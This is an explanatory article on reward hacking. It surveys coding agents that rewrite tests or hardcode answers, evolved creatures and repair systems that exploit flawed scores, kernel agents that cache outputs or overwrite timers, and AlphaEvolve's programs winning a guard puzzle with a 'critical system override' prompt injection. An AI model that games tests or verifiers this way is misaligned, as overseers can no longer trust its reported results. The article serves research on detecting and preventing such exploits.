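# Does stronger search find more loopholes, and can design review predict them?

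## How search finds unintended solutions

Machine-learning researchers call it reward hacking, or specification gaming, when a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Almost any kind of search can produce it. An optimizer generates candidates, such as virtual animals, computer programs or answers to exam questions, and keeps those that score best. Designers seldom have a direct measure of what they want, so they give the optimizer a proxy, or a score that stands in for the goal. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists some common proxies. User ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and unit tests (short programs that check whether code returns the right results) stand in for working code.

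A loophole is a flaw in the proxy, the tests or the environment that lets a candidate score high without meeting the goal. An unintended solution is a candidate that scores well by using a loophole. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) requires that the developers or users did not intend the action and that it scores highly. A program that crashes does not qualify, because it does not score highly. Some writers use "reward hacking" only for what happens during training, while others apply it to any exploitation of a score.

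Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An optimizer literally makes the measure a target, because it keeps whatever scores well.

### A coding agent and its tests

Suppose a company rewards a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, for each test its code passes. The agent tries to fix the code, but two tests still fail. It then changes the expected answers in the test file to match what its code returns, which gives it a perfect score without fixing the program.

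*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a benchmark built around this situation. For each of 154 hard programming problems, the agent gets a folder with four files that it can view, edit and run: the problem statement, a solution file to fill in, a list of test cases, and a script that runs the solution on those cases. The script and the test cases form the verifier, the program that decides whether the task counts as solved. The researchers also hold back 30% of the original test cases, up to ten per problem, and do not tell the agent that they exist. These held-out tests check whether a high score on the visible tests reflects a general solution.

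The folder leaves several loopholes. The agent can write the expected answers into its code, have the code read them from the test file, or rewrite the script. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report from the team that develops the Qwen models, uses the term "test-oracle tampering" for changes to the tests, the expected outputs or the rules for skipping tests. Held-out tests expose much of this, but not all. In three cases, Anthropic's Claude Code passed the visible and held-out tests with a shortcut that worked only because the test cases covered the problem poorly.

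### Four kinds of optimizer

In reinforcement learning, a program called the policy acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. When the policy is a language model, a training step often consists of sampling several answers to each prompt, scoring them, and shifting the model towards the answers that score above the average for that prompt. A loophole can spread only if the policy happens to produce it and it receives a high reward. Each time this happens, the policy becomes more likely to use the loophole again.

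Evolutionary search starts with a population of candidates, scores them all, discards the low scorers and replaces them with randomly mutated copies of the survivors or mixtures of two survivors. The procedure doesn't require any understanding of the task, so a candidate can score as well by exploiting a bug in a physics simulator as by having a well-built leg.

In repeated sampling, the operator draws many answers to the same problem from an unchanged model and submits one that the verifier accepts. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a paper on drawing up to 10,000 samples per problem, warns that unit tests are less thorough than proof checkers and can pass wrong programs.

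A language-model agent searches within a single attempt by writing code, running the tests, reading the error messages and revising. In *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate on ordinary software tasks from 80% to 83% and the rate of cheating on impossible tasks from 33% to 38%.

### Loopholes, ability and inclination

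The question of whether stronger search finds more loopholes conflates three quantities: how many loopholes a design contains, how able the optimizer is to find them, and how inclined it is to use them. Zhong and colleagues created impossible tasks that help separate these quantities. They took tasks from two established coding benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. They told the agents to put the instructions first, so any agent that passes the tests has cheated.

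The number of loopholes depends on the agents' access to the tests. When the researchers hid the tests, successful cheating fell to almost nothing, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and prevented the agents from editing the tests, but an agent could still write code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected output.

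Ability matters because some loopholes take skill to exploit. For example, an agent can return an object whose comparison operator always returns "equal", so that every check succeeds. On one set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 cheated in four ways, including this one, and used each in more than 14% of cases. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder modified the tests in more than 79% of theirs. Their narrower range of methods could reflect ability or habit, and a record of successful cheats is not enough to determine which.

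A model's inclination to cheat can change while its ability and the available loopholes stay the same. On one set of impossible tasks, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases under a loose prompt, but in only 1% under a prompt that told it to stop and explain any faulty test. The choice of prompt made no statistically significant difference to its performance on the original tasks, so the model could have cheated just as well under either prompt.

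Inclination, also called propensity, is how often a system uses a loophole when nobody asked it to. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that propensity needs to be measured separately from capability. More of a capability never hurts performance, whereas too much or too little of a propensity, such as risk aversion, can cause failure. In the paper's experiments, the two measures together predicted behaviour better than either did alone.

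Making a loophole easy helps separate a model's propensity to cheat from its skill at cheating. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models a batch of small tasks, one of which had an empty description file, and told them that a check would look only for an answer in the right format. A model could pass by inventing a summary of the missing article. This takes very little skill, so a low rate of invention should reflect restraint. The separation was imperfect, though, because some models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning could not get far enough in the task to cheat.

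Simple optimizers such as evolutionary search cannot find a loophole without using it, because the mutation that finds it already exploits it. The question of whether a system will exploit a loophole it has found makes sense only for language models.

### Two worked examples

Search strength also has two parts, the number of candidates an optimizer tries and how good it is at proposing them. These can have opposite effects, as the following examples illustrate with invented numbers.

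Take first an optimizer that only tries more candidates. Each candidate has the same small chance p = 0.001 of using a loophole, independently of the others. The chance that one candidate misses the loophole is 1 − p, the chance that n candidates all miss it is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one hit is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The chance that at least one candidate exploits the loophole is about 1% for 10 candidates, 63% for 1,000 and 99.995% for 10,000. A designer who inspects 1,000 candidates therefore has a 37% chance of missing this loophole, and an optimizer that then tries 10,000 will almost certainly find it.

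Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, derive the same formula for independent attempts at a single problem. They show that it misleads when applied to an average over many problems, because a few problems with tiny success rates lower the total. In Iyengar (2026), *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27% per try on 128 problems from a mathematics benchmark. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within ten tries. It actually solves 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of them. This example concerns legitimate solutions, but the same arithmetic applies to loopholes, so an average rate across many designs is little help in predicting when the rarest flaw will turn up.

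In the other example the optimizer gets better at proposing candidates. Each candidate uses the loophole with chance p, solves the task honestly with chance q, and otherwise fails. Both kinds of success earn the same score, and the search stops at the first. The loophole comes first if some number of failures, i, precedes it, so its total chance is the sum of p(1 − p − q)^i over all i, which is

p / (p + q).

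If each candidate has probability p = 0.001 of hitting the loophole and q = 0.01 of hitting an intended solution, the search finds the loophole first about 9% of the time. If a stronger optimizer raises p to 0.005 and q to 0.2, each candidate is five times as likely to hit the loophole but twenty times as likely to hit an intended solution, so the loophole comes first only 2.4% of the time.

This second formula does not depend on the number of candidates, so a larger budget makes the search more likely to end in some success but does not change the mix of successes. Iyengar proves the corresponding result for repeated sampling with an imperfect verifier. As the number of samples grows, the chance of submitting a correct answer rises towards the share of correct answers among those the verifier accepts, and cannot exceed it.

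But if the loophole outscores every honest solution, the optimizer keeps it once it finds it, however many honest solutions it also finds, and the first formula applies. With 1,000 candidates, the weaker optimizer ends up with the loophole 63% of the time and the stronger one 99.3%.

| Illustration | Weaker optimizer | Stronger optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the loophole per candidate, p | 0.001 | 0.005 |
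| Chance of an honest solution per candidate, q | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Loophole comes first, equal scores: p/(p + q) | 9% | 2.4% |
| Share of candidates without an honest solution that pass: p/(1 − q) | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Loophole wins within 1,000 candidates if it outscores everything | 63% | 99.3% |

The table also helps reconcile two findings that look contradictory. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) had models write programs until one passed a basic set of tests, then ran a much larger set. Among programs that passed the basic tests, those written by weaker models were more often wrong. Iyengar instead measured the share of wrong programs that passed. Across 17 models, now old, that share rose with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings can be true because the first is a share of passing programs and the second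 is a share of wrong ones. In the table, likewise, 9% falls to 2.4% while 0.1% rises to 0.6%. The wrong programs that passed mostly had ordinary bugs that thin tests missed and were not attempts to cheat, but any claim that stronger models "hack more" also needs to specify what the rate is a share of.

The formula for equal scores also implies that search should select loopholes most often where honest solutions are scarce. The impossible tasks are the extreme case, since q = 0 and every success is a hack. Gabor's team had nine problems whose tests rejected some valid answers. The numbers are small, but OpenAI's Codex clearly hardcoded test cases more often on these problems, doing so on four of the nine, compared with 0.7% of the 145 problems with sound tests.

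Results from training runs are similar, even though reinforcement learning does not stop at the first success. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small models on coding problems where a model could earn full reward either by solving the problem or by supplying its own lenient test function. Taking more samples per prompt or training on easy problems first could make hacks reach half of all answers sooner. The researchers suggest that problem order has this effect because it leaves hard problems for late in training, when few correct answers remain to compete with the hacks.

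### What would count as evidence

To test whether stronger search makes unintended solutions more frequent, an experimenter has to keep the proxy, the loopholes and the instructions the same while varying either the number of candidates or the quality of the proposals. The experimenter must also count unintended solutions using something other than the proxy, such as held-out tests or human review.

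Comparisons between successive commercial models fall short of this. A new release differs from the last in ability, inclination and training at once, and a fixed benchmark also gets easier for it, which raises q. Gabor's team saw hacking decline across Anthropic's reasoning models but could not rule out that it had moved to harder tasks. This is one reason for the mixed results Rogero reports on whether more capable models hack more often. A cleaner comparison uses the same model and varies how long it reasons. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did this with six models. All six exploited their tasks more at high effort than at low, although the error bars overlapped for three.

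Testing whether people or tools can predict loopholes requires predictions that someone wrote down before the run and scored after it, because almost any exploit looks obvious in hindsight. The natural score is the hit rate, the share of real flaws that the review named beforehand. However, nobody knows the full list of real flaws, so the hit rate can only count those that an optimizer or a later reviewer found. A reviewer can also score well by listing every conceivable problem, which isn't useful, so a good study reports false alarms too.

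Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, come close to this standard. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge. Such judges sometimes accept a lone opening brace, or the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer. For each of 14 such patterns, they measured how often the untrained model produced it and how often the judge accepted it, and called the product of the two rates exposure. In all 12 main runs where the model came to exploit the judge, the pattern it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the judge's highest error rate in only six of those runs.

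For a stricter test, the researchers recorded their predictions before training in ten further runs. In four runs, they blocked one pattern by rule and predicted which other pattern would win. They were right three times, while predictions based only on the judge's error rate would have been wrong every time. In the other six, they set two patterns against each other and correctly predicted both the winner and the window of training steps in which it would take hold. In one pairing, the judge accepted the winner on 61% of problems and the loser on 90%, but the model produced the winner at least 3.6 times as often as the loser.

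This counts as prediction, but it is limited. All 14 patterns came from earlier publications, so the method ranked known loopholes and did not discover new ones. The researchers also had to fine-tune the model to produce the patterns, because only 19 of 174,760 natural responses contained one.

Deng and colleagues instead predict when hacks will take over. They fitted a simulator to ten training runs of a small model and used it to forecast eight held-out training set-ups of a larger one. Its forecast of the typical step at which hacks became the majority was off by 11.3%. Because the simulator needs earlier runs in which researchers have labelled the hacks, it can forecast when a known loophole will take over but can't help a designer who does not yet know the loophole.

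## Evolutionary computation, from virtual creatures to program repair

Researchers who evolve virtual animals and computer programs were already running into loopholes in the 1990s. They mostly treated the loopholes as nuisances, fixed them and told each other about them at conferences. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) published some of these stories in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. The organisers wrote to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32, which represent the work of more than 50 researchers. The people behind each chosen story became co-authors, so the accounts are first-hand.

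Only two of the collection's four categories concern loopholes. "Misspecified fitness functions" covers scores that rewarded something other than what the experimenter wanted. A fitness function decides which candidates reproduce, so it is the proxy in an evolutionary search. "Unintended debugging" covers bugs in simulators or hardware. In 1997, for example, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier and almost immediately got near-perfect scores. The software applied a force so large that the number overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. The other two categories cover solutions that exceeded the experimenter's expectations and solutions that resemble those found in nature, so not all 32 anecdotes are examples of reward hacking.

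### Four cases and their fixes

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks controlling their joints. To get them to move across land, he scored each creature by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve limbs or snake-like motion, but they became tall and rigid and fell over. Some somersaulted as they fell, which carried them further. A tall body starts with potential energy, and speed from falling counted towards the score just as speed from walking did. Sims fixed this by giving each creature time to settle before measuring its speed. The collection reports no further trouble with falling, although his swimming and jumping creatures went on to exploit errors in the simulated physics.

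Peter Krcah, using a different simulator, wanted creatures that jump. He first scored each creature by the highest point its centre of gravity reached. This mostly worked, producing creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that scored well by standing still. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, so that a motionless tower would gain nothing. The new winners scored almost ten times higher. When he watched them, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. Instead of jumping, the creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air. The collection records no third version of the score and no successful fix.

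William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, ideally a new structure like the buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. They used a well-vetted model of the forces between carbon atoms as the fitness function. The search placed all the atoms at the same point, where the model gave a very low energy. The physicists patched the model to forbid this, but the next results also had very low energy and broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

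Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. They could gain an advantage by performing tasks that made them run faster, or by becoming robust to harmful mutations. Ofria wanted to study robustness alone, so he tried to block every mutation that sped up replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, ran the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed flat at first, as he expected, but then began to rise.

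The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. Ofria changed the test to draw its inputs from the same random distribution as the main environment. That helped, but replication rates still climbed because organisms now performed the forbidden tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and its descendants could then benefit in the main environment. Ofria finally fixed the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors.

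The fixes that worked removed the source of the reward. After Sims's change, falling earned no reward, and after Ofria's last change, passing one test no longer protected a fast organism. Krcah excluded only the particular exploit already seen, as did Punch's collaborators, and in both cases the search found another. Four hand-picked stories can't establish this as a rule, but they show that a first fix may not be enough.

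### Why the anecdotes cannot show a trend

The collection does not show whether stronger search makes loopholes more or less common. The organisers asked for surprising stories and then printed what they call a "greatest hits" selection, so the proportion of surprises in it does not show how often they occur. Nobody knows how many evolutionary runs ended with the intended result, and Krcah's "occasionally" is about as close as these four cases come to a rate. None of the cases compares a small search with a large one on the same proxy.

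These cases might be better evidence about prediction, since they surprised one designer after another. Lehman and colleagues suggest this happens partly because fitness functions leave out knowledge that experts hold implicitly. An expert may find a solution so ridiculous that it never occurs to them to exclude it. This would explain how a vetted carbon model could allow every atom to occupy the same point.

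But selection bias also undermines any estimate of how well designers predict loopholes. A designer who foresaw a loophole and closed it had no surprise to submit, so a collection of surprises will show the cases designers missed, however good they are at prediction.

Lehman and colleagues also warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after it has happened. After learning that Sims's creatures fell over, a reader may think anyone could have predicted it. The organisers ask readers to allow for this bias, and consider the experimenters well placed to report their own surprise. That is reasonable, but the experimenters are still relying on memory, in Sims's case of work done more than twenty years earlier.

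### Program repair and its tests

Automated program repair provides better data on how often search finds loopholes, because researchers have run repair systems on fixed sets of bugs and then checked the results. GenProg, an evolutionary repair system, generates altered copies of a faulty program, and its fitness function counts the tests each copy passes. It searches for a patch, a change to the code that makes the program pass every test.

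When MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which got full marks because it contained nothing out of order. In another project, which limited processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses none. In a separate experiment with evolved code, one candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the scoring function then gave perfect marks to it and the other candidates. GenProg had no model of what a sorting program is for, but it exploited the same kind of gap between the tests and the intended behavior as modern coding agents that write code to satisfy particular tests.

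The developers of GenProg reported that it fixed 55 of 105 defects in large open-source programs. Several later papers discussed these patches, but Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) found no earlier systematic check of whether the patches were correct. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, they ran the patched programs on the original test inputs, compared the outputs with the right answers, and then examined each patch that passed to see whether it repaired the defect. They did the same for RSRepair, which searches at random, and AE, which tries to avoid testing equivalent patches twice.

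| System | Patches analysed | Right output on every test input | Correct repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |

Most of GenProg's patches failed even on the inputs used in its own tests, because of flaws in the verifier. For libtiff, a library for handling images, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended without reporting an error, and ignored the image it produced. This let through 137 wrong patches. For php, the interpreter for the PHP programming language, the test script was written in PHP and ran on the patched interpreter. A patch could therefore damage the interpreter so that the script crashed or ended early, and the test system sometimes recorded this as a pass.

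Of the 110 GenProg patches that gave the right output on every test input, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. Typically, only the test that exposed the fault used the affected feature, so a patch could pass by deleting the feature or the faulty check. One defect in libtiff involved a badly written check for integer overflow. The generated patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code. Qi and colleagues argue that such limited tests may be adequate for human developers, who understand the wider program and want it to work, but not for an automatic search.

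Next they repaired the test system, added tests that exposed each bad patch, and reran GenProg on the cases where it had gone wrong. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all incorrect. They added tests for those and ran it again, and it produced no patches. The better tests closed the loopholes but did not lead GenProg to correct repairs. Either its search space contained none for these defects, or its search was too inefficient to find them.

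Qi and colleagues also built a much simpler system, called Kali, which can only remove functionality by deleting code, forcing a branch to go one way, or making a function return early. For each defect that it patched, it had fewer than 1,700 candidate patches to choose from. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 defects, 3 of which it patched correctly. GenProg found passing patches for 18 defects and correct ones for 2, while AE found passing patches for 27 and correct ones for 3. In all three systems, about 89% of the defects with a passing patch had no correct one.

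When a test suite accepts a program with the awkward feature removed, even a crude search will find that solution, and a more elaborate search does not visibly prevent this. The comparison is useful evidence on search strength, but it is not controlled, because the systems searched different sets of candidates.

### What happened when the search space grew

Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems*, came closer to a controlled experiment. They used two newer repair systems, SPR and Prophet, which draw on the same candidate patches but test them in a different order. SPR orders them by hand-written rules, while Prophet uses a statistical model trained on past human patches to put the most likely repairs first.

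Long and Rinard removed 36 of the 105 "defects" because they were deliberate changes of function, which left 69 real ones. They then tested 16 search spaces. The systems could alter the 100, 200, 300 or 2,000 most suspicious statements in a program, with or without each of two extensions that allowed more complicated edits. Every run had a 12-hour limit. The standard space, with 200 statements and no extensions, contained correct patches for 19 defects. The largest space, which had more than twelve times as many candidate templates, contained correct patches for 24.

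Developers want the first patch that passes the tests to be correct. The table gives the results for those 24 defects, summing the figures that Long and Rinard report separately for php and the other programs.

| Outcome | Prophet, standard space | Prophet, largest space | SPR, standard space | SPR, largest space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First passing patch is correct | 15 | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| First passing patch is wrong | 7 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
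| Nothing passes within 12 hours | 2 | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| Wrong share of first passing patches | 32% | 65% | 48% | 56% |

Both systems found fewer correct patches when more were available. Part of the reason is that they had many more candidates to test in limited time. The rest is what Long and Rinard call blocking, where a wrong patch passes the tests before the search reaches a correct one in the same space. The number of blocked defects rose from 4 to 11 for Prophet.

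As a share of all 24 defects, wrong first patches rose for Prophet but fell slightly for SPR, because SPR more often found no patch that passed. As a share of the patches that passed, they rose for both systems, which fits the formula for equal scores, p/(p + q). No defect had more than four correct patches in any of the spaces. Outside php, the explored part of the space typically held hundreds of wrong patches that passed for every correct one, and sometimes a thousand. A larger space contains more of both kinds, but most of the added patches are wrong.

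Long and Rinard widened the range of possible candidates rather than giving a search more or better attempts. The comparison between SPR and Prophet comes closer to varying the quality of the proposals. In the standard space, Prophet's better ordering cut wrong first patches from 10 to 7 and raised correct ones from 11 to 15, but that advantage disappeared in the largest space. The counts are small, and Long and Rinard ran these searches only on defects that had a correct patch in at least one space. The other 45 defects had none, so any patch that passed for them would have been wrong.

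Test quality also made a large difference. The php test suite had 8,471 tests, while no other program had more than 773. The explored spaces for php typically contained tens of passing patches per defect instead of hundreds, and for three defects only correct repairs passed the tests. Even so, Prophet's correct first patches for php fell from 10 to 4 in the largest space, mostly because it ran out of time.

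### Language models as the source of mutations

GenProg's mutations are random. In newer systems, a language model reads the best programs so far and writes the next variants, so the proposals are better and the search needs fewer of them. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, used this approach in its AI CUDA Engineer (2025), which evolves kernels, the small programs that run calculations on graphics processors. The proxy was a kernel's speedup over a reference version, provided its output passed a correctness check.

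The evaluation script had a loophole, and some of the published speed-ups were not real. *EvoEngineer* (2025), a paper on a rival method, re-evaluated the results. The original median speed-up was 1.13 times, and the kernel beat the reference on 63 tasks. When the researchers measured the released kernels again, the median fell to 0.82, so the typical kernel was slower than the code it was supposed to improve, and the number of successful tasks fell to 22. Their own run of the system, with the loophole closed, produced a median of 1.10 and 49 successful tasks.

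The last result suggests that the method had always been able to find real improvements. The faulty script had been selecting the wrong candidates. But the rerun also used a new implementation, so the repaired script may not account for the whole gap between 22 and 49.

Kernel writing has remained prone to this. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), early runs of a coding agent sometimes reported speed-ups of more than 1,000 times because the kernel saved its first answer and returned it on later calls. The researchers then added explicit rules against such tricks to every agent's initial prompt. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), checks rejected 589 kernels, or 14.5% of all agent submissions. The most common exploit, at 6.4% of submissions, was to calculate at lower numerical precision than the task required and convert the result back. Another 3.3% overwrote the timing functions, and 1.6% replayed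 saved outputs. These figures include only what the checks caught, and a single overall rate cannot show whether a stronger agent would have cheated more.

*Kevin* (2025) offers a hint about how strength affects hacking, although it used reinforcement learning rather than evolution. A small 7-billion-parameter model frequently copied or wrapped the reference code instead of writing a kernel. The researchers thought that it seldom produced a correct kernel, so hacked answers were likely the only ones that earned any reward. They switched to a more capable 32-billion-parameter model and still saw some hacking, but of a subtler kind. On tasks that required combining several operations, it combined only the easy ones and left the computationally heavy ones in the original library code. The researchers then gave no reward to any answer that used those library functions. They report no hacking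 rates for either model, so the comparison does not show a measured decline.

### AlphaEvolve's mathematical exploits

The most detailed recent record comes from AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary coding system. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems. A language model rewrites programs that construct or search for a mathematical object, such as an arrangement of points, and a fixed verifier scores the object. The researchers describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited faults in the set-up. One common fault was a verifier that checked only a finite number of places for a condition that was supposed to hold everywhere.

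The first problem they tried had such a fault. The task was to find how large a certain overlap between a function and shifted copies of itself can be, and the verifier estimated the necessary integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and sooner or later it always proposed a highly irregular one that the numerical method misestimated, giving it an impossibly high score. Georgiev and colleagues say they would now restrict the search to bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width, which had worked on similar problems, but they did not try this on the first problem.

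For another problem, they found a fix and showed that it worked. A graph is a set of points, some pairs of which are joined. For any given share of joined pairs, mathematicians already know the smallest possible share of triples in which all three points are joined to each other. These minimum values form a curve, which AlphaEvolve had to find by proposing 100 graphs. Each graph gave one point on a chart, and the verifier connected neighbouring points with straight lines. The score was the area under these lines, which AlphaEvolve tried to minimise.

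The area soon fell below the area under the true curve, which is impossible. The true curve bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two valid points can pass below it, through a region that no graph can reach. AlphaEvolve had spaced its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible.

The repair used two known facts about the curve: it never falls from left to right, and its slope is never greater than 3. From each point, the new verifier drew a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right, then measured the area below all of these lines. The true curve can never rise above any of them, so no choice of points can make the measured area smaller than the true one. This makes the repair stronger than a ban on suspicious spacing. With the new verifier, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve. But the researchers noticed the error only because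 they already knew the right answer, and they would not have had that check on an open problem.

Two further experiments placed a language model inside the verifier. In one, a guessing game, AlphaEvolve evolved programs to identify a hidden function. They could learn the function's value at a point for a penalty or, for a larger penalty, put a simple question to an "oracle", a cheap language model that had been given the function and instructed not to reveal it. Eventually the programs found phrasings that made the oracle state the function, and the best programs were those that did this fastest. Georgiev and colleagues then limited the oracle to "yes" or "no", and counted anything else as "yes". This stopped the leak, but the scores were still noisy because the cheap model often gave wrong answers.

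The other experiment was a logic puzzle about three guards, some of whom lie, and three doors with prizes of $0, $100 and $110. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that should have earned $110 every time, but they averaged only $83 because the cheap models playing the guards couldn't follow the convoluted logic. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve then turned to prompt injection, which means putting new instructions to a model inside an ordinary message. A question containing a "critical system override" that ordered the guard to tell the truth earned the full $110. Selection favoured this loophole because the legitimate strategy could not reach the top score in practice. The researchers don't describe any change to the scoring that stopped it.

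Georgiev and colleagues did close some loopholes by design. In a search for a polygon with certain equal distances between its corners, they divided the error by the square of the shortest side, so that squeezing corners together would not help. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, they required the contacts to lie within a box of fixed size, because the search might otherwise use nearly parallel cylinders to exploit rounding errors. These safeguards suggest that experts can anticipate some exploits, at least familiar ones. But the researchers don't say whether they thought of each safeguard beforehand or added it after a failed run, and they don't count the exploits they missed, so we can't calculate what share they anticipated. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), a later study with AlphaEvolve, still relies on the mathematician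 to design scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics".

Georgiev and colleagues also varied both parts of search strength while keeping the problem fixed. They ran one problem with 2 to 20 parallel threads, and more threads found good constructions sooner but at a higher total cost. They then compared a cheap language model with an expensive one, and the cheap model needed about twice as many calls. This is close to a test of whether stronger search finds more loopholes, but they measured only how quickly AlphaEvolve found good constructions and did not count exploits.

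## Controlled experiments on reinforcement learning with flawed rewards

In a simulator, an experimenter can score every run with both a proxy reward, which the optimizer receives, and a true reward, which it does not. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used simulators in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, the first systematic study of reward hacking in reinforcement learning. They trained small control networks rather than language models, so their numbers are dated. Later experiments still use their method of holding a flawed reward constant, strengthening the learner and tracking both scores.

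### Nine flawed rewards in four simulators

Pan and colleagues used four environments. In a traffic simulator, the policy controls the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In a COVID simulator, it tightens, loosens or keeps a city's social distancing rules. In a medical simulator, it gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane along a river full of enemies.

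The researchers wrote nine flawed proxies for these environments and sorted them into three kinds. A misweighted proxy includes the right considerations but gives one of them the wrong weight. A proxy with an ontological flaw replaces the intended quantity with a different one meant to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of commute time. A proxy with a scope flaw measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time.

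| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Sudden change of behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
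| COVID | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Rewards survival without shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Ontological | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues varied search strength in four ways, mainly by increasing the size of the policy's network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. As networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it dropped sharply at a threshold size, where the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour. They call this a phase transition.

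They tested each of the other three ways of strengthening the agent in a single environment. Longer training in Riverraid raised the true reward at first and then lowered it. Finer control over acceleration in the traffic simulator left the proxy reward roughly unchanged but lowered the true reward. More testing for infection in the COVID simulator, which gave the policy better information, slightly lowered the true reward and had no clear effect on the proxy. The Riverraid run used the misweighted proxy that had done no harm when only the network grew, so a reward that is safe when an agent is strengthened in one way may not be safe when it is strengthened in another.

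The clearest example of a sudden change is the highway merge. Cars on a ramp have to join a busy road, and the policy controls some of them. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged.

An example with invented numbers shows why this raises the average speed. Suppose ten cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all eleven travel at 15 metres per second, and each needs 200 seconds to cover 3 kilometres. If it stays on the ramp, the other ten travel at 20 metres per second and arrive in 150 seconds. The average speed rises from 15 to 18.2 metres per second, because the ten cars' gains outweigh the one car's loss. But the ramp car never arrives. If the simulation stops after 1,000 seconds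 and counts that as its commute, the average commute rises from 200 to 227 seconds.

A designer who had tested only small networks would have seen cars merging smoothly and could not have predicted the change from the trend. Checking the correlation between proxy and true reward would not have helped much either. Pan and colleagues measured it across runs of the same policy and found that it was usually positive, even where larger networks did worse on the true reward. It was negative only in the merging task that used speed in place of commute time. They also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. They scored each detector on how often it ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one, so guessing would score 50%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

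In the COVID case, larger networks came close to good government by imposing restrictions early, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restriction low. The true reward fell because it also counted the political cost of imposing rules before the public could see much illness. For insulin, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and the true reward measured the expected cost of treatment. Many doctors would prefer the proxy reward. In both cases, whether the larger networks did harm depends on which reward the researchers chose to call true.

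The four harmless cases matter just as much in judging whether strength leads to hacking. In Riverraid, the researchers rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's score as the true reward. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose. Some policies did find a loophole that the researchers had not planted, a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level while the clock keeps running.

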